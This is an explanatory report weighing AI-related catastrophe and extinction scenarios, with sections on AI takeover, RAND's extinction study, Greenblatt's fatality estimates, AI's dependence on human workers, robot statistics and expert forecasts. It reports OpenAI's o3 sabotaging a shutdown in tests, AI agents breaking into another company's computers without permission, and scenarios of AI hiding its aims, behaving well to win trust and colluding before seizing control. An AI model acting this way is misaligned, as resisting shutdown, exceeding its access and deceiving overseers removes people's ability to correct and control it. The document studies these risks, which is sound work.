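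Governments already use AI to help choose military targets, as in the war on Iran, but people still make the decisions. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, avoiding oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. The safety report came out in February, before the Hugging Face breach, in which AI showed progress on at least two of these abilities.

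In *AI 2027*, special economic zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. That is more than 20 times the rate in 2024, when factories around the world installed about 540,000 industrial robots in the whole year. *AI 2027* defends this pace by pointing out that countries converted their factories rapidly in the Second World War, and that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory doesn't make its own machine tools, mine its own metal or produce its own chips. A robot economy would have to do all of this to double in a year without human help.

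An AI system would also have to keep people alive until it could do without them. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people supply all three. If a system killed everyone before it had enough robots to do this work, it would shut down when the power failed. A system that planned well would therefore wait, which would give people more time to stop it. It would also behave well in the meantime, so years without trouble would be weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

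### Could people stop it?

People can still stop AI systems today. Parekh reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 holds back from an open coup in 2027 because people could probably still switch it off, but they lose control because they decide not to use that power.

Current models sometimes interfere with being switched off. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. The model was probably trying to finish the problems, and it only got around a small program on the same computer. It could not have stopped someone from turning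 off a data centre.

A more basic objection is that other people would have powerful AI too. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that a world able to create such biological weapons would also have far better defences than ours. He accepts that many of these defences look unrealistic on a short schedule today, but replies that the scenario already assumes extraordinary progress and that it would be inconsistent to let only the attacker benefit. Cleaner indoor air and faster detection of disease, for example, would make it much harder to infect everyone without anyone noticing.

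This objection is strong against a single rogue system in a world with many trustworthy ones, but weaker against the scenario in *AI 2027*, where the same few systems design both the weapons and the defences, and all of them secretly cooperate. Its strength depends on whether at least some powerful AI systems would stay on people's side. Nobody can test that yet for superintelligent systems, though the agents' improvised message board shows that AI agents can already communicate in ways their developers didn't plan.

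### Would an AI in control kill people?

Mass death would require a separate step after an AI took control, just as it would if people lost their influence gradually, though many people who write about takeover treat it as the obvious result. An AI's goal of killing everyone would meet only one of the four requirements for extinction that RAND's researchers have identified.

An AI system might kill people for three main reasons. It might see them as a threat, because they could switch it off or build a rival. It might kill them as a side effect of industry, by heating or polluting the planet or by covering farmland with machines. Or it might want the land, energy and materials that people use. People have driven many species extinct for similar reasons, usually without disliking them.

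An AI system might also have reasons to spare people. Keeping them alive might take almost none of its resources. Training on human writing might make it care about them slightly, or it might want to keep human allies while it still needs them. It might also bargain with people who offered it something it wanted.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, weighed these reasons in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Greenblatt counts an event as a takeover only if AI systems act against their developers' intentions and seize effectively all power without keeping to a deal with people. Greenblatt estimates that such a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would otherwise kill about 35% of people, for an overall average of about 50%.

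| How people die | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industry doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average, under the same condition |
| The AI actively wants to kill or drastically alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

This estimate depends heavily on how little an AI would give up by sparing people. Greenblatt thinks that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. If the AI could eventually spread through space, that delay would lose it less than a billionth of the resources it could reach. Even very slight concern for people could be enough for it to accept the delay. People might still lose the natural world, because an AI with only slight concern for them might boil the oceans and house the survivors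 in a shelter.

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to spare people, and a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough to protect them from industrial expansion. Together, these imply about a 70% chance that the motive would exist and protect people. It could fail if the AI was impatient, if several AI systems were racing one another, or if the AI never acted on such a minor priority. Some of the 85% comes from a very speculative form of bargaining, in which aliens or other distant civilisations reward the AI for keeping humans alive.

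The result depends heavily on that 85%. A reader who accepted the general argument replied that the chance of even slight concern was no more than 10–15%. At 12.5%, people would be safe from industrial expansion in only about 10% of cases. An AI might also satisfy a slight interest in humans without keeping anyone alive. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI kills everyone, stores scans of their brains, and breeds humanlike creatures that approve of its work.

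If killing people greatly improved an AI's chances of taking power, a small preference for keeping them alive wouldn't stop it. Greenblatt points out that a less powerful AI would have more reason to kill, because people would still be able to defeat it. A failed attempt could also kill millions of people, even if the AI never came close to controlling the world.

Greenblatt calls the notes "low-effort" and very speculative. They also use broad definitions, under which a person counts as dead if an AI rewires their brain against their will, and extinction can take up to 300 years. An event has to happen within about five years to count as a global catastrophe, so the 50% isn't an estimate of the chance of one. The notes do give good reason to reject the claim that takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. But most people would probably see even a 25% chance of extinction as an overwhelming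 reason to prevent a takeover.

### Is AI a normal technology?

The best-known alternative to the takeover story is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They also distinguish a system's intelligence from its power, since people decide whether even a very clever system may spend money, run a factory or fire a weapon.

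Narayanan and Kapoor think AI systems can be safe without having perfect aims. Companies already control unreliable workers and machines by limiting their access, monitoring them and installing automatic cut-offs. A system that badly misunderstood its instructions would also fail at small jobs long before anyone gave it a large one. They regard deception as a serious engineering problem, but think developers can find and fix it before relying on a system.

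Supporters of the takeover argument reply that small jobs are a poor test of a system that may be behaving well to gain people's trust. Agent-5 gains power because it does its work so well. The events of 2026 support both sides. OpenAI's limits on access failed before the internal model had reached any customers, so slow adoption offered no protection. But the agents reached only other computers, and nothing similar has happened with factories, farms or armies.

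In a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, they and the *AI 2027* team agreed that AI able to match people at nearly everything would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon that will happen. If METR's estimate is right, progress has sped up most inside AI companies, where people can adopt new AI tools much faster than in a hospital or a power company.

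### A danger that companies could choose not to build

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, thinks the danger comes from one narrow kind of product. In September 2026 several Anthropic employees said publicly that AI could kill everyone, and one of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance above 10% within a decade. Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, replied that they must mean agents that run for days with hacking tools, few safeguards and little supervision. He argues that companies could stop developing these at almost no commercial cost, because customers mostly want something else.

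As evidence, Newport points out that OpenAI checked tens of millions of records of ordinary coding agents at work and found no severe incidents. This is reassuring about everyday use, but a check of that size could easily miss very rare events. If one session in 100 million led to a severe incident, OpenAI would probably have found none, yet several billion sessions would produce dozens.

The dangerous product is also harder to define than Newport suggests. Customers increasingly pay for agents that can work for a long time without help. Companies give models hacking tools partly to find out how dangerous they are, and ending the tests wouldn't make the models less capable. OpenAI's investigation found agents exploiting weaknesses in a training run simply because their normal tools were missing or broken.

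Newport also doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are too uneven. Lifland and colleagues would reply that AI doesn't have to be good at everything to speed up the research that fills in the gaps. Newport still warns that such agents could do great harm without superintelligence. Newport is surely right that people are choosing to build these systems and could choose differently, but it is harder to say whether several rival companies, in more than one country, would all do so.

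### The charge of science fiction

Guerrero-Saade, the security researcher who calls these arguments "sci-fi", works for the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. In an Associated Press story, he said that the arguments "don't really hold water" and appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". His concern about recruitment is reasonable, since a company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful.

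But a company's motives don't determine whether its claims are true, and some of the evidence has embarrassed the companies that supplied it. OpenAI gained little from admitting that its staff had let a test continue after an alarm. The attorney general of Alabama has also subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Sabin. METR's estimate came from outside Anthropic, although Anthropic controlled what METR could publish.

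The charge is fairer for the last three premises. Chin makes a milder version of the complaint, noting that writers mostly describe the risk of extinction vaguely, without concrete steps from current AI to catastrophe. *AI 2027* does supply the steps, but it compares predicting a superhuman system's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Nobody has seen an AI system try to control a country, so any account of what it would do afterwards has to be partly fiction.

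## How the scenarios compare, and whether any could kill everyone

The six scenarios differ most in how many people they could kill and how much warning there would be. The death ranges in the table are judgements based on the evidence for each scenario. They show how many people could die if the scenario happened, not how likely it is.

| Scenario | What would start it | Hardest step | Observed so far | Likely warning | Plausible deaths |
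|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | An attacker or a laboratory accident | Making a disease that spreads widely and kills often | AI improves novices' written work, with no clear effect in the laboratory | Weeks | Thousands to hundreds of millions |
| Nuclear war | Leaders who act on a false alarm or bad advice | An order to launch | A false report from an AI model contributed to plans to board a Chinese ship | Minutes, usually after a longer crisis | Tens of millions to about 5 billion |
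| Automated war | A government, or a border clash that escalates | Building and delivering millions of weapons | AI recommended targets in Iran, but people approved the strikes | Years of build-up, then minutes | Thousands to tens of millions |
| Loss of essential services | Hackers or a software fault | Keeping the power off for months | AI finds serious software flaws | Often none, though many deaths would come days or weeks later | Thousands to over a million |
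| Social breakdown or neglect | Nobody in particular | Food shortages on several continents for a year or more | Fewer jobs for some young workers | Years | Thousands to millions |
| AI takeover | An AI system | Replacing the people it depends on before they stop it | AI agents broke into another company's computers | Possibly none | None to everyone |

The upper figure for nuclear war depends on disputed estimates of famine. The upper figure for a pandemic is based on a disease about as deadly as the 1918 influenza was by the highest estimates, and an engineered disease could be worse. The scenarios overlap, so adding up the rows would count some deaths twice. For example, an automated war could turn nuclear, and an AI system trying to take control could start a pandemic.

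### What the scenarios have in common

Every scenario depends on people's help, at least with today's technology. An attacker needs suppliers, a president needs launch crews, and a rogue AI system would need workers until it had enough robots. People can refuse, as Soviet officers did in 1991, but only if they know what they are helping with, and most of Biopreparat's researchers did not.

Most of the scenarios also require several safeguards to fail. If four safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all four will fail one time in 10,000. But a war or a race between companies can weaken all of them at once, so a long list of safeguards can offer less protection in a crisis than it seems to. If each chance of failure rises to 50%, all four will fail one time in 16.

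AI makes most of the scenarios faster. The exception is social breakdown, which could take years. In a fast-moving crisis, responders could lose valuable time finding out that AI is involved. In a crisis exercise run by RAND, participants advising the American president learned only after about a week of game time that uncontrolled AI agents were behind a cyberattack. RAND scripted that delay, so it doesn't measure how long detection would take. In real life, OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two of its most serious incidents.

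### Where they differ

Public debate tends to recognise only two kinds of danger, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes as people using powerful AI as a weapon and advanced systems escaping human control. A president who believes a false alarm doesn't fit well into either group, nor does a government that stops feeding people it no longer needs. Safeguards against terrorists and rogue AI systems would do little to prevent these cases.

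Killing twice as many people with drones takes roughly twice as many drones, whereas disease, or famine after a nuclear war, can spread without further effort from an attacker. This is the main reason the upper estimates of deaths are higher for pandemics and nuclear war than for automated war.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In 2025, RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They tried to disprove their own starting hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

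In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that his team asked whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. A disaster that left enough people to rebuild the population didn't count. The team examined three means: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis that AI couldn't kill everyone, but failing to find one would prove much less, because the team could have missed something.

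The RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with **nuclear weapons**. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team considered a government giving AI a role in launch decisions, false information persuading a leader to launch, and an AI system taking control of the weapons by hacking. Even if all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads exploded, they could not hit everyone or contaminate all farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes in *Extinction of the human species* that some scholars think people could survive even an asteroid that size.

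Nuclear winter could kill billions, but even under the highest estimates, at least hundreds of millions of people would survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but warns that it would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with any other threat.

**Pathogens.** The team could not tell whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. It thought engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone they reached. Reaching everyone would be harder for an attacker, because isolated communities would shut themselves off as soon as they understood the danger.

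A disease that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors out of 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

These are shares of everyone alive, including people who never catch the disease. The number of survivors is:

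Survivors = population × (1 − share infected × share of infected people who die)

If 1% of people avoid infection, about 80 million survive, even if the disease kills everyone who catches it. Making a disease deadlier therefore can't make up for not infecting everyone.

Whether the survivors could rebuild would depend on where they were as well as how many there were. If the 800,000 were spread evenly, a city of a million people would have about 100 survivors, many of them children or people who needed medical care. They would have plenty of tools and buildings but few doctors or farmers. If all 800,000 lived on a few isolated islands, with their families and farms intact, their prospects would be much better. Some of the survivors would probably be on such islands, because isolation would protect them from infection.

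There is some evidence from nature that disease rarely wipes out a species. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a finding that infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of known extinctions between 1500 and 2008. But this is weak evidence about an engineered disease, or about an attacker who kept looking for survivors.

**Deliberate heating of the climate.** The team thinks more carbon dioxide would not be enough to kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make much stronger greenhouse gases, some of which last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases would leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. The world produces more plastic than that each year.

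Of the three scenarios, this one had the most potential to cause extinction and came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The Sociable quotes the report as calling it a "true extinction threat". But it also had the weakest connection to AI, and the report found it unclear what AI would contribute.

It would also be very hard to hide. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned industrial gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They took about five years to notice, but a programme to release a few hundred million tonnes would be more than 10,000 times as large and would need a huge number of factories and a great deal of raw material. The oceans would also warm slowly, giving governments time to close the factories and perhaps to cool the planet artificially.

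### Several disasters at once

The RAND report acknowledges that an attacker might combine several means, so that none had to kill everyone by itself. It adds that even a surviving population large enough to recover could face a high risk of extinction, because it would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that some of the worst mass extinctions seem to have had several causes. In one, around 252 million years ago, warming combined with acidic, oxygen-poor oceans and releases of gas. The review still concludes that human extinction is "a very high bar", even for several threats together. The individual chances also can't simply be added up. If a war and a pandemic each left 1% of people alive, and surviving one didn't affect the chance of surviving the other, the two together would leave 0.01%, or 800,000 people. But people on a remote island might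 escape both, so the real number would probably be higher.

### The four requirements

The RAND team concluded that an AI system would need four things to kill everyone:

1. The aim of causing human extinction.
2. Control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical factories.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. The ability to carry on without people.

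The last requirement matters because killing everyone would take more than one attack. After society collapsed, an AI system would have to find and kill the survivors while nobody was repairing the power lines it depended on. Vermeer says an AI system missing any of the four requirements would fail, but accepts that developers could create one that meets them all, perhaps unintentionally.

Today's systems are much closer to some of these requirements than to others. AI agents have already acted without permission and gone unnoticed for a time, which is part of the third requirement. They have taken over servers, but nothing like a weapons factory. No experiment has found a model with a lasting plan to kill everyone, and no AI system can keep itself running without people.

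The first requirement is the easiest to dispute. The RAND team argues that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident, because each would take a huge effort against human resistance. That argument is convincing as long as people can resist, but an AI system that had already taken control would have less reason to hide its actions and nobody to stop it, so it could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of its industry.

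### Unknown weapons and unlimited time

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on these dangers, objects in a published reply to RAND that the team looked at three known means of killing people without explaining why an advanced AI system would limit itself to those. A system much cleverer than its opponents might find one that nobody has thought of.

This is a fair criticism of any claim that AI could not kill everyone. In 1900 no list of possible weapons would have included the atomic bomb. ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks technologies nobody has developed yet are plausibly the greatest direct risk of human extinction. But being unable to rule out an unknown weapon is not evidence that one is possible. If it were, no study could ever find extinction unlikely. RAND's work is most useful as a test of the weapons we know about.

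The Observatory's better argument is that an AI system wouldn't have to kill everyone to take control. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, little more than 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. After taking control, an AI system could kill people by any method and over any length of time.

Later events in the Netherlands support this argument. Over the following years, the German occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, using population registers kept by Dutch officials. They could not have done this on the day of the invasion. However, Germany controlled the country with soldiers and police, as well as the fear of more bombing. An AI system would need robots or human collaborators in place of those soldiers and police.

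A longer timescale also changes RAND's analysis. An island community might survive a pandemic by closing its harbour for two years, but that wouldn't protect it from a hostile power that stayed for a century. The survivors would also have longer to resist, though perhaps with little chance of success. The outcome would then depend on whether the AI system could keep itself running for that long.

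### Could AI survive without people?

AI systems rely on people for electricity and repairs, so one that killed everyone before it could manage without them would destroy itself. The research group AI Impacts points out that their specialised chips last only about five to seven years. Replacing the chips takes one of the world's most complicated supply chains, with only a few key companies at each step, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of experienced engineers.

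AI Impacts considers several ways round this problem. An AI system could learn to do everything itself, but it would have to test those skills to be sure of them, and people would notice an AI system making chips more easily than one hiding its aims. It could force or persuade the necessary workers to help, but they live in many countries and would be harder to win over than a small, carefully chosen group. Or it might not care about surviving, but AI Impacts argues that it would then also have less reason to gather power and kill people.

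This last reply isn't completely satisfying, because a system could make a mistake, or prefer a small chance of success to the certainty that people would switch it off. AI Impacts acknowledges that people sometimes kill others and then themselves.

The argument also depends on which technology comes first. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of disputes about AI risk, describes an optimistic version in which superintelligence arrives before AI systems can maintain themselves. If such a system caused civilisation to collapse, it would stop working and some people would survive. If machines that can run power stations, mines and factories arrive first, this protection disappears.

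An AI system might also need much less than a whole economy at first. A data centre, a power supply, a stock of spare chips and some capable robots might keep it running while it rebuilt the rest. More electricity would be available once homes and factories stopped using it. But the robots would break down, and their spare parts come from the same industries that would have collapsed. Chips last five to seven years, so unless the system had stored enough spares to last longer, it would have to restart chipmaking, one of the world's most difficult industries, within that time.

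### How soon could it do without them?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls the necessary milestone a "completely self-sufficient AI population". It would include the AI systems, their chips, and the robots and industries that build and power them. Such a population could keep making more copies of the AI systems indefinitely, even if every person suddenly died. In January 2026 Cotra thought AI might reach this milestone within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

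The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks that is much too soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra published by *Asterisk*, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about why humanoid robots aren't yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is the robots' brains, which are improving quickly. Lee places more weight on their bodies, especially their hands, which must feel an object and apply just the right force to pick it up. A human body can also work for decades and repair itself, while a robot that needs a new part every week may be too expensive to use.

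Lee also cites simpler robots as evidence. Six years ago, small wheeled delivery robots seemed to work well and looked ready to spread everywhere. They still haven't, although the company that makes them has grown a lot. The technology was good enough, but repairs, human supervision and low profits apparently limited their spread.

The number of people AI still needs would be a more useful measure than a single date. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. If the figure is 30 million, AI would still need 300,000 people after 99% of their work was automated, and getting down to 1,000 would require automating more than 99.99% of it. Lee expects that last part to be very hard because the remaining jobs are scattered across mines, forests and crawl spaces around the world.

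But an AI system could become dangerous well before the number of people it needed reached zero. Cotra points out that a few thousand people could be few enough to coerce, or might help willingly. Lee can imagine an AI system directing workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. An AI system could then control the world while still needing people to do physical work.

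### What the robot figures show

Robots are spreading quickly, though not yet the kind that could replace most people. The International Federation of Robotics reported in September 2026 that factories had a record 5 million industrial robots, after installing more than 600,000 in 2025. Most of them repeat a narrow range of tasks. A robot arm that welds car doors, for example, can't go to a power station and replace a broken pump.

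Humanoid robots might be able to do that eventually, but companies bought only about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Many were for research or collecting AI training data, not productive work. Carmakers were typically trying out fewer than 100 in their factories.

Sales then grew quickly. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three counts for the first half of 2026. One research firm estimated worldwide shipments at 19,100, and another at more than 22,000, nearly 300% higher than a year earlier. A Chinese industry group claimed that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. These counts may include different kinds of buyers than the IFR's 7,000, so comparing them directly could exaggerate the growth.

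Reuters also cites a Bank of America forecast of 90,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, which would mean sales nearly doubling every year. If that growth continued, sales would pass 100 million a year in about 2037, roughly the scale Lee has in mind for replacing people. Few products grow that fast for a decade, and the calculation doesn't account for whether the robots would work well. In May 2026 the IFR said it did not expect mass adoption of humanoids as general factory helpers in the near or medium term.

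AI could speed this up by improving the robots and organising the people who make them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that the change would start fairly gradually, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots. It would then accelerate, since replacing human labour would be extremely profitable. Companies would have a financial reason to end AI's dependence on people, even if no AI system had that goal.

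AI's dependence on people is a strong reason to doubt that it could cause human extinction in the next few years, but a much weaker one over several decades. The best signs that this dependence is ending would be robots that can repair one another, cheaper and better robot hands, and power stations or chip factories that run for months without staff. Cotra adds a more speculative possibility, that superintelligent systems might develop tiny self-copying machines and never need large numbers of ordinary robots. In that case, robot sales figures would give no warning.

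### Disasters that fall short of extinction

AI's dependence on human workers doesn't protect most people. If it needed 30 million workers, that would be less than 0.4% of humanity. Those workers would need food, doctors and families, so the total would be larger, but an AI system could in principle let billions of people die and still have enough workers. This dependence also wouldn't prevent mass death caused by a terrorist, a frightened president or a software fault.

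A scenario that wouldn't cause extinction could still be among the worst possible disasters. A disease that left 800,000 survivors would kill almost 8 billion people, and a disaster that killed one person in ten would kill far more people than either world war. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the chance of extinction isn't the only measure that matters. For example, the RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, yet nuclear war has one of the highest possible death tolls of the six scenarios.

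Suppose one disaster has a 1% chance of killing a billion people, and another has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The first would cause 10 million expected deaths and the second 8 million, so someone counting only people alive today should worry slightly more about the first. Someone who also counts the people who would never be born might consider the second far worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that this reasoning is controversial, partly because critics fear it could draw attention away from people who are already suffering.

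Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development to avoid a possible but highly uncertain extinction, because people care a great deal about the benefits. This judgement depends on values as well as evidence, and it doesn't follow from the finding that extinction would be difficult. Vermeer's practical suggestions are less controversial: fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the strongest greenhouse gases, better detection of pandemics and more research on AI safety. All of them could also save lives in disasters far too small to kill everyone.

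## What experts and forecasters estimate

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from less than 0.01% to more than 99%. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from people answering different questions. One forecast might be about an event that kills 50 people by 2050 and another about everybody dying within ten years, though news reports may describe both as "the risk from AI". Comparing two figures requires knowing what event each one covers, how many people it would have to kill, by what date, and what the forecaster had to assume.

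### The 2026 expert panel

The most useful recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly about the future of AI. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the results of the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

The panel consists of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP's earlier survey, *Wave 2* (2025), had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry, so they come from well beyond the field of AI safety.

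In its ninth survey, the institute asked about a global catastrophe related to AI. The 10% is a share of the people alive at the start of the five-year period. Forecasters gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

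| Experts' median estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, but from a very low base of 0.08%, or one chance in 1,250. Even a 0.08% chance amounts to at least 640,000 expected deaths, because the event would kill more than 800 million people.

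The right row depends on how fast you think AI is improving. Lifland and colleagues think AI may well beat top experts at nearly everything before 2028, so they would mostly use the second row. But the rapid scenario also requires machines that are good at physical work, and humanoid robots are still rare. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would put the chance at about 3% by 2050 and 6% by 2100.

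Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into passing protective laws before that happened.

Other answers suggest that forecasters do expect governments to act, though not immediately. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

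The institute also asked about a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. In the rapid world, the median expert put this at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for one related to AI. The institute also calculated the share of this risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. If the 2% estimate for AI in the slow world is 30% of the total, the total there is about 7%. Other dangers would then account for roughly 5% in both worlds, so the experts seem to think AI adds to the existing risks without doing much to reduce them, though this arithmetic with medians is rough.

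### Do ordinary deaths count towards the 10%?

Many people die in any five-year period, even without a catastrophe. Surf Wiki cites World Health Organization figures of 56.7 million deaths in 2016 and about 68 million in 2021, a pandemic year. At 62 million a year, 310 million people would die in five years, or nearly 4% of humanity. A small share of them would be babies born during those five years.

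If these deaths counted, a catastrophe would need to kill only about another 6% of humanity to reach the threshold, or roughly 500 million people instead of more than 800 million. The wording of the LEAP question allows this reading, since it refers to a catastrophe "in which" more than 10% of people die. But the institute probably meant that AI must cause the full 10%. In a 2022 tournament, its question about nuclear weapons counted only deaths the weapons caused, including through nuclear winter.

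Both readings give the same result for most of the disasters researchers have modelled. A repeat of the 1918 influenza would kill at most about 400 million people today, too few to count under either reading. The famine after a large war between India and Pakistan could kill 2 billion, enough to count under both.

A bigger ambiguity is what makes a catastrophe "AI-related". The institute also uses the phrase "directly caused by AI", which might exclude a nuclear war that a president started after an AI system gave a false warning. Some forecasters attributed a large share of the total risk to AI because they could hardly imagine a catastrophe in which AI played no part. Others treated dangers such as war and disease as substantial in their own right. Two people who expect the same future could therefore give different answers.

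### A smaller disaster, and when it might happen

Forecasters gave much higher probabilities for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. The death threshold is close to the one in California's law, but the damage threshold is 100 times as high.

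The institute then asked when the event would happen, on the assumption that it does. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. To get an ordinary probability from these conditional ones, you have to multiply by the chance that the event happens at all:

P(by 2031) = P(by 2050) × P(by 2031, if it happens by 2050)

The experts' estimates imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25), and the superforecasters' estimates imply about 18% (0.70 × 0.25). The same method gives 31% and 35% for 2035. Multiplying medians is only an approximation, but it would be a serious mistake to read the 25% itself as the chance of such an event by 2031.

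People may struggle to agree on whether the event has happened. The strike on the school in Minab killed three times the threshold number of people by the Iranian authorities' count, but officials and companies still dispute how much AI contributed. If people can't settle that for one missile strike, they will have trouble with an event where AI was only one of several causes.

Forecasters most often chose cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the likely causes of such an event. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next. They thought transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon were less likely. This ranking is for events that meet a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion, which a bad blackout could reach. It doesn't show which causes are most likely to kill a tenth of humanity, because a pandemic is much more likely than a blackout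 to kill that many people.

### Forecasts of democratic decline

The panel's forecasts about democracy are relevant to the danger that governments might neglect people they no longer need. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without assuming anything about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster expected that number to stay about the same through 2040.

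The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada would become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three would. Forecasters with higher estimates argued that AI would improve tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

These are large probabilities for countries that have mostly been democracies for generations. But they aren't forecasts of mass death, because most authoritarian governments still feed their people.

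### The MIT and Queensland study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

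The study divided the dangers of AI into 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they thought it would get over five years. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks, then assuming practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

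Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if no new safeguards are introduced. The table shows the average estimate for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
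| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Safeguards reduced the average for all 24 risks, but none fell below 5%. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%.

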